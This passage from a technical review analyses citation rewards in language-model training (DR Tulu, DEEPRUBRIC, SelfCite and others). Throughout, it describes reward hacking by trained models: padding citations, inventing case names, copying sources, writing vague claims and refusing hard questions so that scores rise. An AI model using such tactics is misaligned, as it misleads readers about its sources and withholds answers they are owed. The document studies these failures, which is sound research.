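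| Claim | r | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, fully supported, evidence relevant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partially supported, evidence relevant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, not supported, evidence relevant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited, not supported, evidence irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cited, at least partially supported, evidence irrelevant | 1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
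| Uncited, needs no source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The precision judgment changes the score only when the judge finds that the evidence supports the claim but is irrelevant to it. A consistent judge should almost never give that pair of answers, so this F1 depends almost entirely on recall (r). If a claim needs a source, an irrelevant citation scores 0, the same as no citation. Adding an irrelevant citation to a good source doesn't lower the score either, as long as the longer evidence doesn't confuse the judge.

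The reward does penalize one form of over-citing. A transition or summary that needs no source scores 1 without a citation, but 0 if the agent adds a citation that doesn't support it. The reward therefore discourages such citations on sentences that the judge would exempt, but not on factual claims.

Adding exempt sentences, which need no source, can raise the citation reward because the system averages the score over all claims. Suppose a report makes ten claims that need sources and eight have full support, for an average of 8/10. If the agent adds five exempt sentences, the average rises to 13/15, or 0.87, although the same two claims still lack support. The average has a weight of 0.6 in the citation reward, so the five sentences add 0.04. Finding a good source for one of the two unsupported claims instead would have added 0.06.

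The other 0.4 of the citation reward depends on whether the citations are real, measured as the share of distinct snippet identifiers in the report that match snippets the agent retrieved. A report whose only citation is real gets the full 0.4. If one of ten identifiers is invented, the reward falls by 0.04, which is more than the 0.015 that a single claim is worth in a report of 40 claims. This strongly discourages the agent from inventing sources, but it doesn't check what the real ones contain.

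### What happened to DR Tulu's citations

Shao and colleagues tested the model on the 100 test questions of SQAv2, a benchmark of scientific questions that require long answers. From the end of supervised fine-tuning to the end of reinforcement learning, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. Precision rose more even though the reward's precision term should have had almost no effect. This isn't surprising if most claims cite one source, because the same improvement then makes the claim supported and its citation correct.

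The benchmark used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge, while training used GPT-4.1-mini, so the gains don't depend on a single judge. Training reward alone is a less reliable measure of performance. When Shao and colleagues skipped SFT in a comparison run, the agent reached a higher training reward but performed much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest that agents may learn the training judge's preferences.

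The trained agent averaged 35.8 citations per SQAv2 answer. Without a matching count for the SFT model, this figure doesn't show whether reinforcement learning increased the number. High precision suggests that few citations were completely irrelevant, but it may not rule out duplicates, depending on how the benchmark counts them.

Turning the citation reward off and on again gave some evidence of what it contributed. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650 because it had converged, no longer seemed to improve performance, and greatly slowed training with its many calls to the judge. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had fallen. *DEEPRUBRIC*, a later paper that compares its own agent with DR Tulu, reports intermediate scores that show part of this decline.

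| DR Tulu checkpoint | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric coverage | SQAv2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 | 72.3 |
| Step 1,000, reward off | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Step 1,900, reward off | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| Final, reward back on for the last 650 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |

Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4. By the end of training, precision had returned to its earlier level, but recall had fallen further. Rubric coverage rose throughout, so the agent may have included more of the required content without finding sources for all of it. These differences are small for 100 questions, especially since Shao and colleagues found that the same search query can return noticeably different results from moment to moment.

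Another experiment seems to contradict the decision to bring the reward back. Shao and colleagues split the run at step 650 and continued to step 1,300 with the citation reward in one branch and without it in the other. Averaged over four benchmarks, the branch with the reward scored 60.6 and the one without it 61.2. On SQAv2, the only one of the four whose overall score includes citation quality, they scored 86.4 and 86.7, respectively. Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the rubrics, not the citation reward.

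Both observations can be true. The experiment reports overall scores, and the SQAv2 score is the average of four measures, only two of which concern citations. This average can hide a decline in citation quality. In the checkpoints above, both citation measures fell from step 1,000 to step 1,900, while the overall score rose by 0.1 because rubric coverage improved. The experiment also covered only 650 steps, while Shao and colleagues brought the reward back 2,700 steps after switching it off. A slow decline in citation habits could easily be too small to notice in 650 steps.

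Both branches had already trained for 650 steps with the citation reward, so the experiment can't show how the agent would cite if it had never had the reward. It does show that continuing the reward brought no immediate gain in overall scores. The large early improvement might come from the citation reward, from rubrics that favor well-sourced reports, or from both.

### One sample report

Shao and colleagues print a complete report from the trained agent about how a variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease. The report contains 39 citations to 14 snippets, and five of those snippets account for 25 of the citations. It cites a PubMed entry on familial hemiplegic migraine most often, six times.

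The report often makes a point in ordinary prose and then adds a cited sentence that restates a source. For example, it recommends laboratory tests on cells, then says that catalogs of variants emphasize the need for such tests and cites one of those catalogs. Near the end, it repeats almost the same sentence and cites the same catalog.

This style suits the reward. The agent cites a claim by wrapping it in a tag, and the judge checks the tagged text against the snippet, so a restatement is likely to pass. If the system counts each repeated restatement as a separate claim, each one also raises the average, much as exempt sentences do.

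However, the report can't show that the reward caused this style. Shao and colleagues also print an example answer from SFT, and it already contains ordinary prose followed by restatements with citations. The agent's instructions also require it to support every nontrivial claim. Repeated citations can be legitimate too, since one review article may support several different points. To measure the reward's effect, researchers would need to count repeated citations in many of the reports the agent wrote before and after reinforcement learning.

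### Negative rubrics

DR Tulu's training includes another mechanism that might limit padding. In each round, the agent writes eight answers to a question, and a language model compares them and proposes new scoring rubrics. Positive rubrics reward strengths that some answers share. Negative rubrics penalize faults, and Shao and colleagues intend them to catch reward hacking as it appears.

A negative rubric could in principle penalize an answer for citing the same source in every paragraph, but only while some of the eight answers in a group avoid this padding. The system discards any new rubric on which all eight answers get the same score, then keeps at most five of the rest, favoring those with the widest spread of scores. If all eight answers are equally padded, the system discards any new rubric against padding. Keeping the rubric wouldn't help, because GRPO learns only from score differences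 within the group.

The judge that applies the rubrics receives the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the text of the cited snippets. It could detect visible clutter or repeated identifiers, but it couldn't determine whether a plausible citation is irrelevant.

Shao and colleagues tested negative rubrics on a different problem. They trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request for a survey of a research field, without search tools, and some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code. In the version with evolving rubrics, negative rubrics against the code appeared, and the code became less common than in a version with one fixed criterion. The method can therefore suppress an obvious fault that some answers share, but the experiment didn't test padding because the model had no retrieved sources to cite.

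### How much a citation is worth in DEEPRUBRIC

*DEEPRUBRIC* (June 2026) adapts DR Tulu's citation reward for another agent based on Qwen3-8B. Its total reward weights the rubrics at 0.5, answer format at 0.2, citations at 0.2 and the number of searches at 0.1. The citation part again combines an average F1 over claims, weighted 0.6, with a score for citation structure, weighted 0.4.

The published judge prompts confirm that the precision term has little effect. The judge can rate a claim as partially supported only if the evidence supports more than half of it, but can rate the evidence as relevant if it supports some of the claim's key points. Evidence that passes the support test should therefore almost always pass the relevance test. According to a figure caption, the relevance test applies to each snippet, but in the prompt the judge receives all the snippets together and gives them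 a single rating.

The prompt for rating support may also encourage copying. In its description of full support, the statement and the matching parts of the snippet are "almost identical", so an agent that paraphrases a source could get a lower rating than one that repeats the source's wording.

The structure score differs more from DR Tulu's. It is the product of three factors. The first is the share of identifiers that are real. The second is the share of cited passages that have at least four words or similar units and at least 18 characters, which discourages the agent from attaching citations to single words or punctuation marks. The third is 0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n, where d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report and n is the number of distinct real sources divided by six, capped at 1.

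The factor n directly rewards citing more sources, which DR Tulu's citation reward does not do. A new source counts toward n even if the judge finds that it doesn't support the claim. The factor d similarly rewards evenly spaced citations, whether or not the factual claims are evenly spaced.

These rewards are a small part of the total. A single claim in a 40-claim report adds 0.2 × 0.6/40, or 0.003. The table compares this with the effect of other changes, assuming the report's other citations are valid and well spread and the judge makes no mistakes.

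| Change in a 40-claim report | Change in total reward |
|---|---|
| One claim goes from no support to full support | +0.003 |
| One claim goes from partial to full support | +0.001 |
| An irrelevant citation to a source already in use joins a supported claim | 0 |
| The report cites one more distinct source, up to the sixth | about +0.003 |
| The report cites a seventh distinct source | 0 |
| One of ten distinct identifiers is invented | −0.008 |
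| One of seven equal rubric criteria rises by one grade out of four | +0.018 |

Each of the first few sources cited adds almost as much reward as a supported claim, even if the source supports nothing. But this bonus is limited to six sources, and the agent reaches that limit quickly. DR Tulu's SQAv2 answers average about 36 citations, so a report of similar density would probably cite six different sources even without the bonus. Once every answer in a group has reached the limit, the bonus no longer affects training.

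The format reward includes 0.04 for having any citation, and the structure score adds at least 0.058 if a report without citations gets nothing for structure, as in DR Tulu. Together with the claim it supports, the first valid citation is worth about 0.10, more than 30 times as much as a later claim. The agent therefore has a much stronger incentive to cite something than to improve a particular citation.

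The rubrics also penalize dropping important claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses an average of seven criteria per question. If the criteria have equal weight, losing one grade on one criterion lowers the reward as much as losing support for about six claims. The agent should therefore keep a poorly sourced claim if a rubric requires it. It has no such incentive to keep claims that the rubrics don't cover.

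### Results with the adapted reward

*DEEPRUBRIC* reports SQAv2 scores at several points in training. Qwen3-8B with search tools but no additional training is the starting point.

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After SFT | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| After 140 steps of reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 72.2 |

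SFT on 200 example research sessions from GPT-5.1 produced most of the improvement, raising citation precision by 30.2 points and citation recall by 21.1. Reinforcement learning then added 7.6 points of precision and 10.8 of recall. In DR Tulu, reinforcement learning contributed more than SFT, but the two agents ended with nearly the same scores. Good citation habits can evidently come from examples as well as from rewards, so a high final score is weak evidence of which was responsible.

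Between steps 75 and 140, recall stopped rising while precision gained another 2.2 points. Precision would more likely have fallen if the agent had been adding many irrelevant citations. The agent could still have added redundant citations that support their claims, which is also possible in DR Tulu. The ablation in *DEEPRUBRIC* varies how the rubrics are written and keeps the reward weights fixed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the citation reward.

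## Experiments that selected or trained for longer citations

High citation scores can hide padding, so a more direct test is to keep a model's statements fixed and measure how much it cites. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *SelfCite* while developing a citation reward that doesn't need human labels or a separate support judge. Their results are the clearest controlled evidence that a model can learn to cite more without improving its citations.

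### The SelfCite reward

In SelfCite, the model receives a question and a long document with numbered sentences. After each statement in its answer, it lists the numbers of the sentences that support the statement. A citation is a set of sentences from that document, not a web page the model had to find. Citation length is the average number of tokens in the cited text.

The reward comes from the model's own probabilities. For each statement, the system calculates how likely the model would be to write the same words if it saw only the cited sentences, and how likely if it saw the document without them:

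reward = log P(statement | cited text only) − log P(statement | document without the cited text)

The first term is high if the cited text is sufficient to produce the statement. The second is low if the cited text is necessary, meaning the model would be unlikely to write the statement without it.

This formula does not penalize length. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a citation leaves both probabilities, and so the reward, unchanged. Adding a helpful sentence raises the first probability or lowers the second, which increases the reward. The reward falls only if the added sentence distracts the model and makes the statement less likely. In a document without such distractions, citing every sentence earns the maximum reward. Real documents contain some distractions, so citing everything would score slightly below the maximum.

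Repeated facts add an incentive to cite more. Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.5 when the text contains a certain fact and 0.005 when it doesn't. The table shows the reward, using natural logarithms, for a document that contains the fact once and one that contains it twice.

| Cited text | Fact appears once | Fact appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One irrelevant sentence | −4.6 | −4.6 |
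| One copy of the fact | 4.6 | 0 |
| One copy and ten irrelevant sentences | 4.6 | 0 |
| Every copy of the fact | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| The whole document | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If a fact appears twice in the document and the model cites only one copy, it can still write the statement from the other copy when the cited text is removed. SelfCite removes all the cited text at once, so it rewards the model for citing every copy. These duplicates are penalized under the removal rule for citation precision, which removes one citation at a time.

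### Choosing the longest citation

Chuang and colleagues first used the reward for best-of-N sampling. They started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on answers with citations. For each statement, the system sampled ten lists of sentence numbers and kept the one with the highest reward. Many samples were identical, which left an average of 4.8 different lists. The statements never changed, so the model couldn't improve its score by dropping claims.

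A further experiment replaced the reward with other selection rules, including one that always chose the longest citation. GPT-4o judged the results. The table gives citation recall, precision and F1 on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents. Citation length is averaged over all five datasets in the benchmark, so it corresponds only roughly to the HotpotQA scores.

| Selection rule | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
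|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Most probable list | 62.7 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Longest list | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| SelfCite reward | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| SelfCite reward, no length cap | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |

Choosing the longest list made citations 67% longer. Recall rose by 5.7 points and precision fell by 4.3, and F1 still rose by one point. F1 therefore mildly rewarded padding, even though it includes precision. (The reported F1 scores are lower than the harmonic means of the columns beside them, probably because the benchmark computes F1 for each answer before averaging.)

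This was a mild form of padding because the rule could only choose among lists the model had proposed as plausible citations. It couldn't attach the whole document to every statement. The SelfCite reward also produced a much higher F1 with much shorter citations. An F1 reward would therefore score well-chosen citations above padded ones if both were sampled, but it would still score padded ones above the model's ordinary citations.

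Shorter citations weren't always more precise. Selecting the list to which the model assigned the highest probability reduced citation length by 11% but also lowered precision by 2.4 points.

The SelfCite results depended on a length limit that wasn't part of the reward. Chuang and colleagues excluded any list that cited more than 384 tokens in total, unless the list cited only one sentence. Without this cap, citation length rose from 93.4 to 121.9 tokens, precision fell by 1.7 points, and recall rose by 0.7. This fits the derivation, because the reward itself doesn't discourage a longer list.

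With a tighter cap of 256 tokens, the average citation was 84.5 tokens long, close to the original 83.5, and F1 was 66.4. About half of the 4.7-point gain from the usual cap therefore came with almost no extra length. The other half didn't necessarily come from padding, since a tight cap also excludes correct citations that need several long sentences. Raising the cap to 512 tokens gave a precision of 82.2 and an F1 of 68.5, so small differences between these settings may be noise.

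### How training amplified a small difference

Sampling ten citations for every statement is slow, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They used SimPO, a form of preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike many such methods, SimPO doesn't compare the model with a fixed earlier version of it.

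The SelfCite preference pairs were built from 2,000 documents and questions. In each pair, the rejected answer was the model's original, and the preferred answer made the same statements with citations selected by the SelfCite reward. These citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model could learn to favor longer citations without learning which sentences to cite.

To remove this shortcut, the team used length balancing, which made both answers in a pair cite the same number of sentences. If the rejected answer cited fewer sentences than the preferred one, they added citations to random sentences near those it already cited. If it cited more, they removed some citations at random. They also trained one model without this step and another with SFT on the preferred answers.

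| Model | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 68.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 98.7 |
| Preference training, balanced | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Preference training, not balanced | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |

Without balancing, the model's citations became 83% longer and their precision fell by 15 points. On the benchmark, selection with the reward had lengthened citations by only 12%. If the training pairs had a similar difference in length, preference training amplified it. A pair records which answer is better, but not by how much or why, so a small but consistent difference in length can have a large effect.

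SFT on the same preferred answers raised citation length only to 98.7 tokens and barely changed precision, so the longer examples alone don't explain the padding. It probably came from contrasting them with shorter rejected answers, which repeatedly taught the model that the longer citation was better.

The unbalanced model's recall was five points lower than the balanced model's and only 3.6 points higher than before training, even though citing more text should make a statement easier to support. Simply choosing the longest sampled list did better on both measures, with a recall of 66.5 and a precision of 73.6. The unbalanced model had apparently learned to cite more sentences without learning which ones to cite, though long citations may also have led the judge to make errors.

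The comparison between the two preference-trained models doesn't fully isolate the effect of length. Balancing removes the length difference, but the random citations it adds are mostly wrong, so it also gives the model examples of padding to avoid. Some of the 19.4-point gap in precision may come from these examples. They don't affect the comparison between the unbalanced model and the model before training, whose precision was 15 points higher.

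In another experiment, the rejected answers were copies of the model's own answers with the citations randomly shifted by three to ten sentences. Training on these pairs alone reduced precision to 50.5 and F1 to 41.6. Chuang and colleagues suggest that random shifts don't resemble the mistakes a model normally makes.

### Longer citations with more training data

Balancing didn't stop citations from getting longer. Chuang and colleagues varied the number of training pairs. Their result for 2,000 pairs is the same as the balanced model's, so they apparently used balancing in every run.

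| Training pairs | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 4,000 | 68.5 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, the model cited more than twice as much text as before training, and its F1 had fallen almost back to the original 64.1. A developer who tracked only F1 would see that training helped and then stopped helping, but would miss the steady increase in citation length (see the length column), which began while F1 was still improving.

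Chuang and colleagues attribute the decline to off-policy training, in which a model learns from answers collected before its training began. As the model changes, those answers become less like the ones it would now write, and SimPO has no fixed reference model to limit how far it changes. The model may then overfit to biases in the pairs. For example, the preferred answers could still cite longer sentences, because balancing matches the number of cited sentences but not their length in tokens. The experiments didn't test this possibility.

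Training in rounds gave some support to the off-policy explanation. After each round, the team used the updated model to create 2,000 new pairs from different documents. Performance kept improving over three rounds, with the largest gain in the first. The team suggests that PPO, which trains on the model's current answers, might do better still, but they didn't try it. Training on current answers would address the drift away from old data, but it wouldn't add a length penalty to the reward, so the model could still learn to over-cite.

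These experiments were narrower than a research agent's work because the model cited sentences from a document it was given and didn't search for sources. The tests of length balancing and training size also used only one starting model and measured citation quality on one dataset. In the main results, preference training lengthened the citations of a second model, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, from 83.0 to 90.2 tokens, while its average F1 rose from 65.7 to 69.9. This was a much smaller increase in length than the first model's, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the model and its earlier training.

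### Citation counts under online reinforcement learning

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B online with GRPO to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward increased with the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped the result at three. The reward did not depend on whether the cited cases existed or supported the answer, or on whether the answer was correct.

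On 320 test questions, the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. Answers also became longer, from 107 to 193 words, but this accounts for only part of the increase, because citations per 100 words rose about sixfold.

Relative to their normal variation, length changed more than citation count, even though length had the smallest weight. This is probably because the original model seldom cited anything, so training had few citations to reinforce, whereas every answer has a length. As answers grew longer, more of them reached the 256-token limit before the required final line, and the share with a readable yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

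The citations themselves were doubtful. In a smaller set of 84 answers, Sahoo and Shenk found 12 case names after training. All 12 passed a format check, but five of them were the same name, "Boxx v. Long", which they interpret as a memorized pattern. They recommend counting only citations that appear in a database of cases. This would remove the reward for invented cases, but irrelevant real cases would still count.

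The experiment used one model and one training run, and it compared citation counts only before and after training. It shows that online reinforcement learning can raise citation counts when it rewards citations directly. A citation recall reward gives credit only when the judge accepts that the citations support the statement, so its effect on citation counts could be much weaker.

Training runs that reward citation quality often report different measures. *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains an agent to answer questions from retrieved images and text, plots citation precision during training. Precision rose slightly without a citation reward and more with one, but it can rise whether the number of citations increases, decreases or stays the same. Shao and colleagues used benchmark scores to compare training with and without their citation reward, and those scores don't show whether the reward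 changed the number of citations.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) provides a closer parallel to citation recall. It trains a model to compare two answers and criticize them, and part of the reward depends on how well the model's criticisms match those written by people. When this part measured recall, the model learned to write far too many criticisms, and its benchmark performance fell while its training reward increased.

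Switching to F1 didn't solve the problem permanently. Late in a longer run, the model began repeating criticisms, and its answers became too long. The reward for matching human criticisms rose while the reward for choosing the better answer fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition.

F1 should discourage extra criticisms that match nothing, but it can reward repetition if every copy of a good criticism counts as another match. ALCE's precision rule can likewise reward duplicate sources. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes these failures without giving figures. Because criticisms aren't citations, the comparison is only an analogy and doesn't measure over-citing.

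### Citation counts from one training stage to the next

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) counted citations at successive stages of training. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, recording its hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any models. It covers three families of open models, with four versions of each: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), and the final release. For the two Tülu 3 families, the last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

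Every version answered the same 900 questions on law, medicine and other academic subjects under four different prompts. The models had no search tools, so they cited from memory. The table gives the average number of citations per answer, with the share of answers that cited anything in parentheses.

| Model family | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 (21%) | 0.89 (62%) | 1.37 (80%) | 1.41 (80%) |
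| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 (19%) | 0.91 (67%) | 1.39 (84%) | 1.39 (84%) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 (5%) | 0.76 (55%) | 1.33 (76%) | 1.31 (76%) |

More than half of the increase came from SFT, and nearly all of the rest came from DPO. The final stage, online reinforcement learning, changed almost nothing, so this kind of training doesn't increase citations by default, at least with the rewards used for Tülu 3.

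Much of the overall increase came from models citing sources in more of their answers, rather than citing more sources per answer. Dividing the two figures in each cell gives the average number of citations in answers that have at least one. For Tülu 3 8B, this average rose from 1.2 in the base model to 1.8 in the final release, while for OLMo 2 it was 1.7 in both. DPO raised the average by 19% to 27% from its level after SFT. This resembles the growth in SelfCite, but Naboulsi didn't vary the training data or the reward, so the cause is unknown.

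The extra citations were often invented. On questions about real but obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. These rates are approximate because they depend on an automated judge. Naboulsi checked a sample by hand and found that 78% of the citations the judge had flagged were fabricated.

Among models that had gone through SFT or later training stages, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect. Naboulsi acknowledges that these models may follow instructions more readily, and so supply sources whether or not they know any. More citations also raise the rate mechanically, since one invented source is enough to count an answer as fabricated.

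Naboulsi then tested whether a simple scoring model would rate the answers with more citations higher. The model used only four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It scored the final OLMo 2 release above the base model in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 51.6%, with most pairs tied. The number of citations therefore explained nearly all of the difference in scores.

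This shows that a crude judge could reward citation count, but not that the judges used to train these models did so. Half of the answers used to train the scoring model came from post-trained models, so it may have learned to recognize such answers by their extra citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

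## Whether precision rewards lead to fewer citations and dropped claims

A reward that penalizes useless citations could push an agent too far the other way. Besides finding better sources, an agent can raise its citation precision in four ways:

- **Citing fewer sources per sentence.** The claims stay the same. Readers lose nothing if the removed source was useless, but they lose a check if it was a good duplicate.
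- **Leaving sentences uncited.** The claims stay, but readers can no longer trace some of them.
- **Dropping or softening claims.** The agent omits a statement that is hard to source, or replaces it with one so vague that almost any source supports it.
- **Staying close to the source.** The agent copies or lightly rewords a passage, so the support judge is almost certain to accept the citation.

Citation precision can rise in all four cases. To tell them apart, an experiment would also have to count citations, uncited sentences, supported claims and copied text, and none of the experiments below includes all four counts. As derived earlier, rewarding citation recall gives an agent a reason to delete claims, but rewarding precision alone doesn't.

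### One short answer with one citation

*MCite-RL*, from August 2026, trains an agent to answer questions about images of document pages. The agent retrieves a page, crops it in steps, and gives a short answer with a rectangle drawn around the evidence. Every training question has a known correct answer and rectangle.

The reward adds four scores: one for retrieving the right page early, one for matching the known answer exactly, and two for citations. The main citation score is the area where the agent's rectangle overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. The other is the share of the correct rectangle that lies inside the agent's last crop. The reward is zero if the agent skips retrieval, cropping, the answer or the citation.

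The paper calls its main score "citation precision", but the score penalizes citing too little as well as too much. A rectangle that covers half of the correct area and nothing outside it scores 0.5, as does one that contains the whole correct area but is twice as large.

The table compares training without the citation scores and training with them, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Training used only Wiki-VISA questions.

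| Model and test set | Answer accuracy (%) | Citation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Wiki-VISA | 54.20 to 60.00 | 20.56 to 36.05 |
| 7B, FinRAGBench-V | 17.65 to 21.81 | 15.40 to 37.22 |
| 7B, MMLongBench-Doc | 31.58 to 35.04 | 12.97 to 30.12 |
| 3B, Wiki-VISA | 48.80 to 51.60 | 27.97 to 33.45 |
| 3B, FinRAGBench-V | 10.76 to 13.27 | 25.16 to 27.04 |
| 3B, MMLongBench-Doc | 24.72 to 27.64 | 19.03 to 22.22 |

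Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. The paper reports a gain of 5.89 points, which matches the average gain over a plain retrieval system, but that system differs from the agents in more than the citation reward. The 3B agent was slightly less accurate than the plain retrieval system on two of the three test sets.

The training curves mentioned earlier are consistent with the final scores. Without a citation reward, the citation score soon leveled off, and adding the reward helped even on the two test sets not used in training.

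The accuracy gains depended partly on the answer reward. When the researchers removed it from the 7B agent's training, the Wiki-VISA citation score rose from 36.05 to 41.65 and accuracy fell from 60.00 to 53.20. When they instead removed the main citation reward and kept the one for the last crop, the agent made its crops too large, and its citation score fell to 13.15, below the 20.56 it reached with no citation reward. Rewarding coverage of the evidence without penalizing excess therefore led to padding here too.

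In this setting, the agent has almost no way to cite sparingly or drop claims. It must give one citation, so it cannot cite less often. A vague answer fails the exact match, and a missing answer loses the whole reward. Staying close to the source is usually right when the answer is a name or number on the page. The results show that a citation reward and an answer reward can work together on short questions, but cannot show what an agent would leave out of a long report.

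### References recalled without search

*Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, an unreviewed student report by Goyal for Stanford's CS224R course, describes a small test on a task where the model can choose how much to cite. Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions with references that exist. The model had no search tool, so it recalled every reference from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases but didn't check whether it supported the answer.

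The reward is the number of real references minus twice the number of invented ones, divided by the total number of references. The reward also falls by up to 0.1, depending on the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1.

The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps. Goyal checked for reward hacking, including citation stuffing and abstention, and found neither. The average number of references rose from 7.2 to 7.7 per answer, and no sentence had four or more citations.

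In the audit, answers that earned a positive reward after training averaged 7.5 references, compared with 7.7 for all answers. Before training, positive-reward answers averaged only 2.5 references. But only four of the 160 test answers (2.5%) earned a positive reward after training, and about three did before, so the average over all 160 answers is much better evidence that the model didn't start citing less.

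The model would have scored higher by giving no references. If a share v of the references is real, the main part of the reward averages 3v − 2, which exceeds the −1 for an answer without references only when v is above one third. The model's share was 14.5% before training and 23.3% after it, with average rewards of −1.56 and −1.31. It probably didn't learn to omit references because it rarely did so, which left training little to reinforce. A longer run, or a model that sometimes omits its references, might have produced a different result.

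Training made the references less specific. The share with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as more careful citing, since an invented DOI often leads to the wrong paper. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model also replaced a relevant-looking study with better-known papers on anxiety and epilepsy. The audit counted references but not claims, so it doesn't show whether the answers became vaguer.

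### Rewards for the share of supported sentences

Stronger evidence that models drop content comes from a reward without citations. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a few passages, and rewarded the share of sentences in the answer that the passages support. This is close to measuring citation recall when every sentence cites every passage. The models couldn't remove citations or leave a sentence uncited, so they could raise the score without better grounding only by copying, writing less or writing less informative sentences.

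The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. The drift penalty is a common safeguard that discourages a model from moving away from its original behavior.

| Training | Sentences supported (%) | Words per answer | Words copied (%) | Refusals (%) | Correct short answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
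| With a drift penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With drift and copying penalties | 92.0 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Training with the reward alone shortened answers by about four fifths. The share of answers with no sentence in the model's own words rose from 15.4% to 81.0%. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied when at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words taken from the passages. Adding the penalty on copying reduced it, but the model then declined to answer most questions.

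Llama-3.1-8B made its claims vaguer instead. Its most frequent sentences after training included "A song was released", which is supported because the question already mentions a song. Its answers averaged 7.6 words and earned a reward of 99.8%, but contained only 0.5% of the correct short answers.

The drift penalty made the damage smaller and less uniform. The next table shows averages over five datasets. Its second column counts sentences written in the model's own words and accepted by a judge that was not used in training.

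| Model, before and after training with a drift penalty | Supported original sentences per answer | Refusals (%) | Words copied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.17 to 2.03 | 4.9 to 23.3 | 28.1 to 27.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.16 to 1.59 | 5.3 to 43.9 | 29.8 to 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.06 to 1.10 | 4.7 to 4.0 | 38.0 to 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.93 to 0.89 | 4.3 to 3.2 | 40.3 to 49.4 |

The same reward led the Qwen models to refuse more questions and the Llama models to copy more. Each result after training comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the rise in refusals is too large to dismiss. Refusals were concentrated where sourcing was hardest. On two datasets of open-ended and specialist questions, the Qwen models refused between 44% and 76%.

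Scoring each sentence separately, rather than the whole answer at once, largely prevented the loss of original content. The number of supported original sentences stayed about the same for three models and rose from 2.16 to 2.42 for Qwen3.5-4B, although copying increased for all four. Pham and colleagues also tested a reward that credits only supported sentences that are neither copied nor already implied by the question. Models trained with it wrote a median of 46% more supported original sentences than before training. Both alternatives still required support from the passages, so the loss of content came from how the whole-answer reward counted sentences.

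### The parallel in factuality training

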